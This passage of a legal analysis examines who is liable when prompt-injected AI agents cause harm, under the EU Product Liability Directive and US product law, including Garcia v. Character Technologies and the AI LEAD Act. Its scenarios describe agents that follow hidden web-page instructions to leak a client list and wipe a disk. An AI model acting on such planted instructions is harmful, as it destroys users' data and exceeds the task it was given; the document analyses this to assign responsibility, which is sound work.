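The delay matters because a person generally cannot rely on a directive alone when suing a private company. Courts in a state without a new law would have to apply the old national rules and interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible. A victim who lost compensation because of the delay might have a claim against the state, but pursuing it would be slow.

Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it, but Reed Smith found differences between countries. Finland will continue, as the directive permits, to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption in complex cases, though it is less clear that the directive permits this.

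### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, sells one under their own name or trademark, or makes one for their own use. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Under recital 13, a provider of an AI system is also a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A web page with a hidden instruction is therefore not a defective product, and a victim would have to sue the page's author under other rules.

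The recital mentions AI systems but not the models inside them. A model is almost certainly software under the directive, and it becomes a component when an assistant maker builds it into a product. That should also be true if the assistant only calls the model over the internet, because a component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's developer and the assistant maker are both liable.

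| Party | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Component manufacturer, or manufacturer of the whole product if it also sells the assistant |
| Assistant maker | Manufacturer |
| Company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand | Manufacturer |
| Tool author | Manufacturer of a component or of a separate product, unless the tool is non-commercial open-source software |
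| Deployer who only sets up and uses the agent | Not liable under the directive |
| Deployer who substantially modifies the agent | Manufacturer of the modified agent |
| Attacker | Liable only under other law |

A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service (uses it commercially). Connecting one more tool through a menu will rarely count as a substantial modification, since the agent's maker designed it for that. A business that took an open-source agent, removed its confirmation screens and gave it control of customers' machines would be much more likely to count as a manufacturer. It could still escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the agent it had not changed.

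Cline's issue-sorting bot would have been a borderline case. Cline combined Anthropic's software with its own instructions and permissions for its own use, and the definition of a manufacturer includes people who make products for themselves. But Cline could argue that it had only configured a finished product. A clearer case is Januschewsky's example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. He thinks she does not become a manufacturer, though she remains liable for mistakes in her letters under the ordinary rules.

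Many of the largest AI companies are American. A European victim can sue them as manufacturers, and can also sue their importer or authorised representative in the EU if they have one.

### Tools from other companies

An assistant may use tools that its manufacturer did not write. Under Article 8, the manufacturer is liable for a defective tool if it was integrated or connected within the "manufacturer's control", which means that the manufacturer did this itself, or authorised or consented to a third party doing so.

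Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to forbid the component. On this reading, an assistant maker that supports MCP is not automatically liable for every faulty MCP server its users install.

Recital 50 contains the opposite example. A company sells a smart television and presents it as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker, even though the defect arose after the sale. The outcome differs from recital 18 because of how the manufacturer presented the product, not because of who wrote or installed the app.

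| How the tool reaches the user | Is it within the assistant maker's control? |
|---|---|
| The assistant maker builds it in | Yes |
| The assistant maker supplies it as a separate download | Yes |
| Another company supplies it, but the assistant maker presents it as part of the product | Yes |
| The assistant maker only recommends it | No |
| The user adds it through an open standard, and the assistant maker only made that possible | No |

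A directory of approved tools falls between these cases. Suppose an assistant maker reviews each outside tool, rejects some, and puts an install button beside the rest. The maker could call this a list of recommendations, but a claimant could reply that approving a tool after review means authorising its connection. If courts agreed with the claimant, makers would have a bad incentive to check other people's tools less, since this could reduce their liability for them.

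The assistant maker is always liable for defects in the assistant itself, which weakens the incentive. Under Article 7, courts deciding whether the assistant is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An assistant that lets text from one tool trigger a destructive action through another may be defective even if neither tool is defective and its maker did not consent to either.

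A tool author has no similar protection. According to recital 36, if someone adds a component to a product without the product manufacturer's consent, the victim can still sue the component's maker, as long as the component is itself a product. The author of a commercial MCP server would therefore be liable for its defects whichever assistant the user connected it to.

### Free software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Contributing code to such a project or posting it in a public repository does not make someone a manufacturer. Non-profit organisations are usually exempt as well. But under Recital 14, software supplied free of charge still counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

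Anthropic's Git server would have been a difficult case, because the recitals don't settle how to treat a company that gives away a tool to make its paid product more attractive. Anthropic charged nothing for the server, outsiders helped write it, and its code was public, but it was useful to customers of Anthropic, which sells access to Claude. Januschewsky considers a similar situation, a free tool that a business offers on its website, and thinks the business context probably matters more than the price, though he isn't sure.

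Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, even though the volunteer who wrote it is exempt. A company that ships a hobbyist's file tool with its AI assistant therefore takes on liability for the tool's defects, and has a reason to inspect the code.

Nobody takes on that risk if the user installs the hobbyist's tool. The author is exempt, and the assistant maker did not consent to the connection merely by supporting MCP. Someone harmed by a bug in the tool would have to show that the assistant was also defective, or bring a negligence claim against the author under national law. Many MCP servers are free and come from individuals, so this gap could affect many users.

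### What makes an agent defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular victim expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and cybersecurity rules. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

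The hardest question under the directive is what people are entitled to expect of an agent. No model in Gray Swan's competition resisted every attack, so a manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model that can't be fooled. That seems right, but the claimant doesn't have to show that the model should have resisted every attack. The public may reasonably expect that an agent fooled by a web page will not be able to erase a disk without asking. On that view, the defect lies in what the product allowed the model to do.

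Under the Directive, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice that the agent "may follow malicious instructions" would not be enough. The Directive also treats the behaviour of people who operate machinery without full concentration as part of foreseeable use. That could cover a user who has approved forty harmless steps and approves the next one without reading it.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better product or a later update of the same product exists. A claimant therefore could not win just by showing that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, or that the Git server's maintainers later removed its most dangerous tool. Such facts could still support a claim alongside other evidence.

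A security hole can also be a defect, for example if the product breaks a safety-related cybersecurity requirement. Many of these requirements will come from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of products with digital elements. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the act's duties for manufacturers start in December 2027. In October, a German parliamentary committee approved the bill to implement the act, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026). It has its own regulators and penalties, but victims could also use a breach of the act as evidence of a defect.

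Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software error leads to compensation. This is especially true of prompt injection, because the model may work exactly as its developer trained it to and still do something its user never wanted.

### Proving it

The claimant bears the burden of proof. This would be hard for most victims of an injected agent to meet, because they may not know what the agent read or why it acted. The directive therefore helps claimants with access to evidence and with presumptions.

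Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to recital 42, the defendant may also have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. The maker of an AI assistant could have to produce a readable account of the pages its agent opened and the tools it called. The defendant can also request evidence, so the victim may have to hand over records from the damaged computer.

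The court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The usual example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that erases a disk when its user asked it to summarise an article looks similar. The manufacturer might answer that nothing malfunctioned, since the model followed an instruction and the file tool carried out the model's command. But the user bought one product, and that product as a whole did something very different from the task. The presumption would be weaker if the user had asked the agent to free up disk space and it deleted the wrong folder.

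A further presumption applies in complex cases, where the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and adds that claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works to establish that difficulty. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

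Poor records could hurt the company more than the victim. Under recital 46, a product that fails to keep a log required by EU or national law is in breach of a safety rule, and the court presumes that the product is defective.

### Defences, and the pressure to supply updates

Manufacturers of physical goods have long been able to avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product left their control. Article 11 keeps that defence but largely removes it for software. The defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

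The directive treats any product that the manufacturer can still update as within the manufacturer's control. Recital 51 states that the directive creates no obligation to supply updates, but a company that leaves a dangerous vulnerability unpatched can be liable for the resulting harm, so the practical effect is much the same. An assistant maker that stops supporting an old version might still be able to update it, and so might remain liable until the general ten-year time limit expires.

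A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control after the sale, a court can also consider what became known later. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023, so a company launching an agent in 2027 could not plausibly call it undiscoverable. The company might argue that nobody had yet thought of the wording used in the attack. This defence should fail if the defect is the agent's unrestricted power to act on what it reads, because that danger does not depend on the wording.

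A model developer has a better defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from instructions its manufacturer gave. The developer could argue that its model was fit for reading documents, and that the assistant maker made it dangerous by attaching powerful tools without a confirmation step. This argument would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model as ready to run such tools unsupervised.

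Cline's obvious defence over the unauthorised release would have been that it never placed version 2.3.0 on the market, because a thief published it. Users could have replied that the earlier versions were already defective, since Cline had left a way to send malicious updates to them. It is uncertain whether a program's safety includes the security of the account that publishes it.

### The attacker's fault and the victim's

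Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The manufacturer therefore cannot blame the attacker, although a defendant in a negligence claim could. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The claimant must still show that the agent was defective, because a successful attack does not prove this by itself.

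The same rule applies to a careless deployer who is not the victim. Suppose an employer gives an agent far too much access, and a planted instruction makes it delete an employee's private photographs. The employer is a third party in the employee's claim against the agent's manufacturer, so the employer's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. National law might let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the employer.

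A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, helped to cause the damage. The directive leaves the size of the reduction to national courts. Recital 55 gives the example of a person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented or reduced the damage.

The word "negligently" is important. A user who ignored three clear security notices would have little excuse for not updating, but most users of Anthropic's Git server could not have known at the time that the September release was a security fix. A manufacturer that blames users for missing an update should have to show that it told them why the update mattered.

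A user's careless approval of an agent's action is harder to judge. If it was foreseeable that tired users would approve anything, the approval screen may be part of the defect. A court could still find a particular user at fault, for example for approving an action plainly labelled as deleting the whole disk.

### Who finally pays

Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable to the victim. National law and the companies' contracts govern how they share the cost, so an assistant maker might pay a user and then ask the model developer to cover part of it.

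Under the directive, a manufacturer that integrates software from a micro or small enterprise (roughly, one with fewer than 50 staff) can agree by contract not to recover from that enterprise the compensation it pays to an injured person. A three-person company that writes a calendar tool could use such a clause to avoid a ruinous claim from the manufacturer. The injured person could still sue the company directly.

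Contracts cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to victims under the directive. Terms of service that cap damages at one month's subscription, or make the user responsible for everything the agent does, would have no effect on a victim's claim. National laws cannot cap this liability either.

### A freelancer's laptop

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property that a person uses exclusively for work, but it does cover a laptop used for both work and private life. The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use of a file excludes it.

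In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator buys an agent in 2027 and installs it on the laptop she uses for both work and private life. She asks it to summarise a web article. An instruction hidden in the page makes the agent email her client list to a stranger and then wipe the disk, which holds family photographs and client files.

| Loss | Cost | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
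| Recovering the family photographs | €900 | Covered, as private data |
| Getting the laptop to start again | €150 | Probably covered, as damage to property with mixed use |
| Redoing the translations | €3,000 | Excluded, as data used for work |
| Fee lost through a missed deadline | €2,000 | Excluded if she missed it because the files were gone |
| The leaked client list | Unknown | Excluded, as a data leak |

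She could recover at most €1,050 of the €6,050 in known costs, or about 17%. If a court found her 20% at fault, perhaps for putting off a security update, she would receive €840.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The manufacturer could argue that a laptop with no working software is not damaged, since the hardware is intact. If the court disagrees, and she missed the deadline because the laptop would not start, she may even recover the €2,000 fee, because the directive covers all material losses that result from damage to property. The laptop repair would be excluded if the laptop's maker had built the agent into the machine, because the directive does not cover damage that a defective component does to the product containing it.

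If she could download the photographs again from a backup at no cost, there would be no material loss to compensate. If nobody can recover them, their market value is close to zero, and any payment for their sentimental value depends on national law. A recovery firm may charge one price for the whole disk, and the directive has no rule for dividing it between the photographs and the client files.

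Her claim looks fairly strong on liability. The agent did something far outside the task, so she could rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. She could sue the assistant maker and, if the model's tendency to follow instructions like those on the web page made the product defective, the model developer too. The file tool carried out the agent's delete command, so its author would probably not be liable. Neither company could reduce its liability by blaming whoever wrote the web page.

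The new rules also make small claims easier. Januschewsky notes that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. But few people would go to court over €1,050, so a group action on behalf of many users might be more realistic. The claimant would have three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

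### Losses the directive leaves out

If the agent had sent €5,000 from the translator's bank account to a criminal, the directive would not have helped her, because it does not cover purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies that sell agents under their own brand, and contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive's ban on contractual exclusions would not invalidate such a policy, since the ban protects only claims under the directive. Most of the shopping and payment attacks that security companies have found on websites would therefore fall outside the directive.

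Companies cannot claim for their own losses either, so a business whose agent deleted its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The translator would have to do the same for her client files. For leaked personal data, she or her clients could turn to data protection law, which the directive does not affect.

The European Commission had planned to make some of these other claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given people and businesses access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption of causation when they sued over harm from AI under national fault rules. It would have covered claims against careless deployers as well as manufacturers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

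Some lawmakers want to bring back AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in late October that the parties supporting the Commission's president were divided over whether to do so. A Green member rejected the idea that liability is bad for innovation, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The new directive already covers an exploding charger, but it doesn't cover a freelancer's lost client files or a business's lost database.

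## US product liability after Garcia v. Character Technologies

Software is a product under the EU directive, but the United States has no equivalent statute. Product liability there is mostly state law made by judges, so an American victim of a prompt-injected agent would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. The best-known ruling on that question, Garcia v. Character Technologies, concerns a chatbot that had no tools and nobody had attacked.

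### A chatbot and a boy's death

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play fictional characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models.

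In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants argued that Character Technologies' app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead.

Florida follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by legal scholars that courts may adopt. The section gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The newer Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, for example in cases that blamed violence on video games. But in a 2022 case against Lyft, a Florida trial judge held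 that the company's app was a product. The claimant, who was hit by a driver, alleged that the app had distracted the driver, so the complaint concerned the app's design rather than any idea expressed in it.

In Garcia, Judge Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia's complaints about the design concerned the app's failure to check ages, its lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms its makers had given the characters. Her other complaints concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide.

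Most injection claims would concern design more clearly than Garcia's did. A person whose agent deletes a folder after reading a web page is complaining about what the software did. A company would also find it harder to argue that a delete command is protected speech, since Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that even the chatbot's conversation was speech. If an agent only gives a bad recommendation, like the one that moved an overpriced apartment to the top of the list, its output is closer to the information that courts have refused to treat as a product.

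### Still no settled answer

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the claimant could then win. Such a ruling does not decide the merits, as The Dispatch explains. Garcia never had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused her son's death, because Character.AI settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). No appeals court reviewed the reasoning either. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately against a refusal to dismiss, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes, and Judge Conway declined in July 2025 to certify the question for an early appeal. Her reading of Florida law does not bind other judges, including Florida's own.

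Law firms have read the ruling differently. Morrison Foerster titled its article *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, while Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. Both go a little too far. Conway held that the app was a product, but only for some of the claims in one lawsuit.

Many more suits have followed, so far without a clear answer on whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026 a judge brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers how the courts will manage the cases, not whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to pause another suit against OpenAI, also on procedural grounds,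 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

AI companies still contest whether product liability applies to chatbots. In May, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI's motion concerns three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

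In a California case against Meta and YouTube, the judge would not extend product liability to social media, but in March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing features that harmed young users. The verdict suggests that some claimants can win without product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should now extend it to social media.

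### Should AI count as a product?

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Catherine Sharkey makes the fullest case for applying product liability to AI. She points out that judges have repeatedly adapted the law to new technology. In the early twentieth century, they let injured people who had bought a car from a dealer sue its manufacturer. They adopted strict liability later, when mass production hid the causes of accidents from the public. Sharkey also expects lawsuits to uncover information about risks that regulators don't yet know about, as lawsuits over medicines have done.

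Her test for a product is whether a claim arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. A popular agent easily meets this test, but the test is awkward to apply to small tools. A file server with a million users might count as a product while one with fifty might not, even if both have the same coding error.

Courts exempted services from strict liability mainly to protect professionals such as doctors and accountants, whose work depends on individual judgement. The maker of an agent that prepares tax returns could argue that the agent does an accountant's work, so the maker should be liable only for negligence, as an accountant would be. But an accountant's mistake usually affects one client, whereas a design flaw in an agent is present in every copy.

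Opponents object on grounds of both precedent and consequences. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so it is unclear whether strict liability applies to language models. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's treatment of the speech question "cursory". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries about the number of suits. He thinks early rulings like this one may give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

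These objections have less force against agents than against chatbots. An agent's ability to delete a disk without asking is a fixed feature, which its maker can inspect before release. Google's objection is about dynamic outputs such as conversations, which nobody can inspect in advance the way an engineer inspects a brake. Goldman's fear about the volume of litigation still applies, since one successful attack could harm thousands of users at once.

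### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) is more demanding, because the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Sharkey notes that this strict version has not spread widely. But most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form, and a safer alternative is usually good evidence when they do.

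The choice of state could therefore matter a great deal. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). California uses both tests, but its Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only where they know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A company would argue that consumers have no everyday experience of how a language model ranks its instructions. The claimant would argue that ordinary users know an assistant should not wipe a disk when asked for a summary.

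A tool author who left out a check that was easy to add would have the weakest defence of the possible defendants. Anthropic's Git server ignored the setting meant to confine it to one repository. It would probably fail either test, because an ordinary user expects a setting to work and the missing check took only a few lines of code.

Federal courts do not allow a claimant to prove a defect with a repair made after the injury, though they may admit the repair if the defendant disputes that the safer design was feasible. California's courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases. In federal court, a fix that someone publicly proposed before the injury would be less likely to be excluded. A GitHub user appears to have proposed such a fix for the ignored setting.

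Anthropic could also point out that it gave the server away. But the Restatement (Third) covers businesses that give away a product to promote their other commercial activity, and this seems to include Anthropic, which sells access to its model. The rule probably wouldn't cover a hobbyist with nothing to sell.

A model developer's better argument is that no known design removes the weakness. No model in Gray Swan's competition resisted every attack. But section 2 refers to risks that another design could have "reduced or avoided", so the claimant need not describe a model that nobody can fool. Permissions, filters and the separation of trusted from untrusted text are also design choices, and Anthropic's tests show that filters can stop a large share of attacks.

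This reply works better against a developer that also sells the assistant, because that developer decides what the model may do with its tools. A developer that sells only access to a model doesn't make that decision, so the claimant would have to identify a better way to train the model itself. A competitor's lower attack success rate would help, but an expert would still have to explain what the defendant should have done differently and how much less useful the change would have made the model.

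A case against an assistant maker is likely to focus on default settings, because many users never change them. If an agent can send mail and delete files without asking by default, the obvious alternative is the same agent with a confirmation step for those actions. The maker would answer that constant confirmation requests annoy users and that people stop reading them. A jury could accept that argument for routine edits but reject it for erasing a disk, because few people do that often enough for a confirmation step to bother them.

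A maker has a stronger defense, particularly against business customers, if it ships its product with the safe setting on and lets customers turn it off. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), which concerned a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm, New York's highest court held that such a product is not defective if the buyer knows the product and the option well, can judge the risk in its own use, and could use the product reasonably safely without the option in some normal circumstances. Cline knew its repository far better than Anthropic did, and it had switched on an option that Anthropic described as risky in its documentation. This reasoning would not help a maker much against a private user who clicked "always allow" in the first week.

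### Warnings that reach the right person

A claimant could also allege a failure to warn. Sellers generally need not warn about obvious dangers, but an instruction hidden in a web page is not obvious to someone who asks an agent to summarize the page.

The right warning depends on who will read it. A model developer usually deals with other companies, and many courts let a supplier rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass on a warning when that reliance is reasonable. An assistant maker has no such customer to rely on, and a general statement that AI "can make mistakes" would not warn users that the assistant might follow strangers' instructions.

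A seller's duty to warn can continue after the sale. Sharkey cites section 10 of the Restatement (Third), which applies when a seller knows or should know that a product poses a substantial risk to people or property. She concludes that AI developers cannot test a model before release and then ignore what they learn from its use. This rule may threaten tool authors more than the one on design. The Git server's maintainers removed its most dangerous tool in September 2025, but no public entry explained the danger until December. A user who lost files in between could argue that removing the tool without explanation did not warn users of the danger.

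Combinations of tools raise a harder question, because each tool's developer could blame somebody else's program. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship's equipment could have to warn about asbestos in parts that others added later. She suggests that an AI company may likewise have to warn about, or guard against, what others do with its product. The decision is narrower than that, because it is a rule of maritime law and applies only where the product requires the dangerous part. An assistant that supports MCP doesn't require any particular server. A claimant could still borrow the Court's reasoning that the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn about the whole. This is also true of the maker of an assistant that brings the tools together.

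OpenAI denies any duty to warn in one of the Florida State University suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The alleged criminal in that case was the chatbot's user, whereas in an injection case the user is the victim and the criminal is a stranger. The company therefore has someone to warn and knows in general terms what to warn about.

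### When a model is only a component

Garcia's claim against Google matters for model developers because Google had not made or distributed the app. Judge Conway let the claim go ahead under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), which covers component makers. A component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

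Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and had supplied computing services the app could not exist without. Conway thought this was enough at that stage to allege substantial participation. She added that it would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. She contrasted an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker, which the court did not consider substantial participation.

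A developer that sells the same model to every customer through a standard connection resembles the seat maker, or has done even less. The claimant would then need to show that the model itself was defective. The second route becomes realistic if the developer's engineers helped a customer connect the model to its payment system and advised that no approval step was necessary. Sharkey points to the California Supreme Court's reasons for holding component suppliers strictly liable, including that a supplier may be the only business the victim can reach.

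The rule fits tool authors less neatly, because the user often integrates the tools. A sound mail tool does not become defective when a user installs it beside a web reader, and its author took no part in that decision. Anthropic was slightly more involved with its Git server, because the project's sample configuration set it up alongside a file-writing server. A claimant would certainly argue that this was substantial participation, though it is doubtful that a few lines of sample text are enough.

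### When the loss is only money

The economic loss rule would defeat many injection claims even if the agent were a defective product. In product cases, the rule generally bars tort claims for purely financial harm and for damage to the product itself. The US Supreme Court gave the usual explanation in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ship turbines that damaged only themselves. A buyer can bargain over the risk that a product won't work, and the price will reflect it, so contract law should govern such losses.

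Suppose the freelance translator whose agent wiped her laptop lived in the United States and had the same losses in dollars.

| Loss | Amount | Likely position in US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the family photographs | $900 | Recoverable if erased files count as damaged property |
| Getting the laptop to start again | $150 | Probably recoverable, as damage to property other than the agent |
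| Redoing the translations | $3,000 | Same as the photographs |
| Fee lost through a missed deadline | $2,000 | Recoverable if it results from damage to her property |
| The leaked client list | Unknown | Probably barred |
| Money the agent sent to a criminal | $5,000 | Probably barred |

American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether data is property that can suffer physical damage. The translator could recover the first four items in full, or $6,050, if her court accepted that it is, but she might get only $150 if it did not. She would receive up to €1,050 under the EU directive, which, unlike the US rule, distinguishes work files from private ones.

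The economic loss rule is especially hard on businesses. A company whose agent paid a false invoice could usually sue only under its contract, and software contracts often cap damages at the fees paid and exclude lost profits. Most users of the unauthorised Cline release lost only the time they spent checking their machines, which also counts as financial loss. The rule protects the tool author, the model developer and the assistant maker, however poorly they designed their products. A consumer might still have a claim under a state law against deceptive trade practices if one of them had promised a level of safety that it did not provide.

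### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle several of these questions nationwide. It would treat every AI system as a product and let people sue its developer in federal court. A claimant could allege careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. In the last case the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

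To prove careless design under the bill, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as the Restatement requires, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly apply this requirement to strict liability claims, so courts would have to decide whether a claimant could avoid it by suing in strict liability. Under the bill, "design" includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A model developer therefore could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had programmed the model to obey web pages.

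The bill defines an AI system so broadly that an ordinary tool, such as a Git server, might qualify. The definition covers any software that facilitates actions toward a set objective and uses computational methods that affect real or virtual environments. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, for personal use or for others. The bill does not exempt free software, so a hobbyist whom the EU directive protects could face strict liability.

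The bill would treat deployers much more leniently than developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system in a way the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated, or if it intentionally misused the system. Using the system as the developer intended would not count as modification or misuse. An employer who carelessly gave an agent access to everything would therefore usually escape liability under the bill, although state negligence law might still apply. Cline might still be liable under the bill, because it assembled its own bot and could count as that bot's developer.

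A careful deployer could still be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. The deployer would have a right to recover the money from the developer, but an insolvent developer may be unable to pay. When both are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. That wording is puzzling, since joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole.

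The bill's most important change for victims of injection is that it defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". The translator could claim for the stolen $5,000 and the leaked client list as well as her files. The bill would also void contract terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability. A company whose agent emptied its account might have no claim of its own, though, because the section on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, even though the headings refer to harm "to business or consumer".

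The sponsors argue that the bill leaves companies free to decide how to make their systems safe. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it "does not prescribe certain steps" for developing them. If passed, the bill would apply to any suit filed afterwards, even over earlier harm, so users of the faulty Git server could rely on it.

The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, and it was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a state bill from February, has similar rules for developers and deployers.

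Congress has since turned to narrower proposals. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for liability for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party. His bill with Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help people harmed by an agent they never used.

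Another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If that override extended to ordinary product liability, claimants could lose the state rules Garcia relied on. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection.

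## Negligence and the lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

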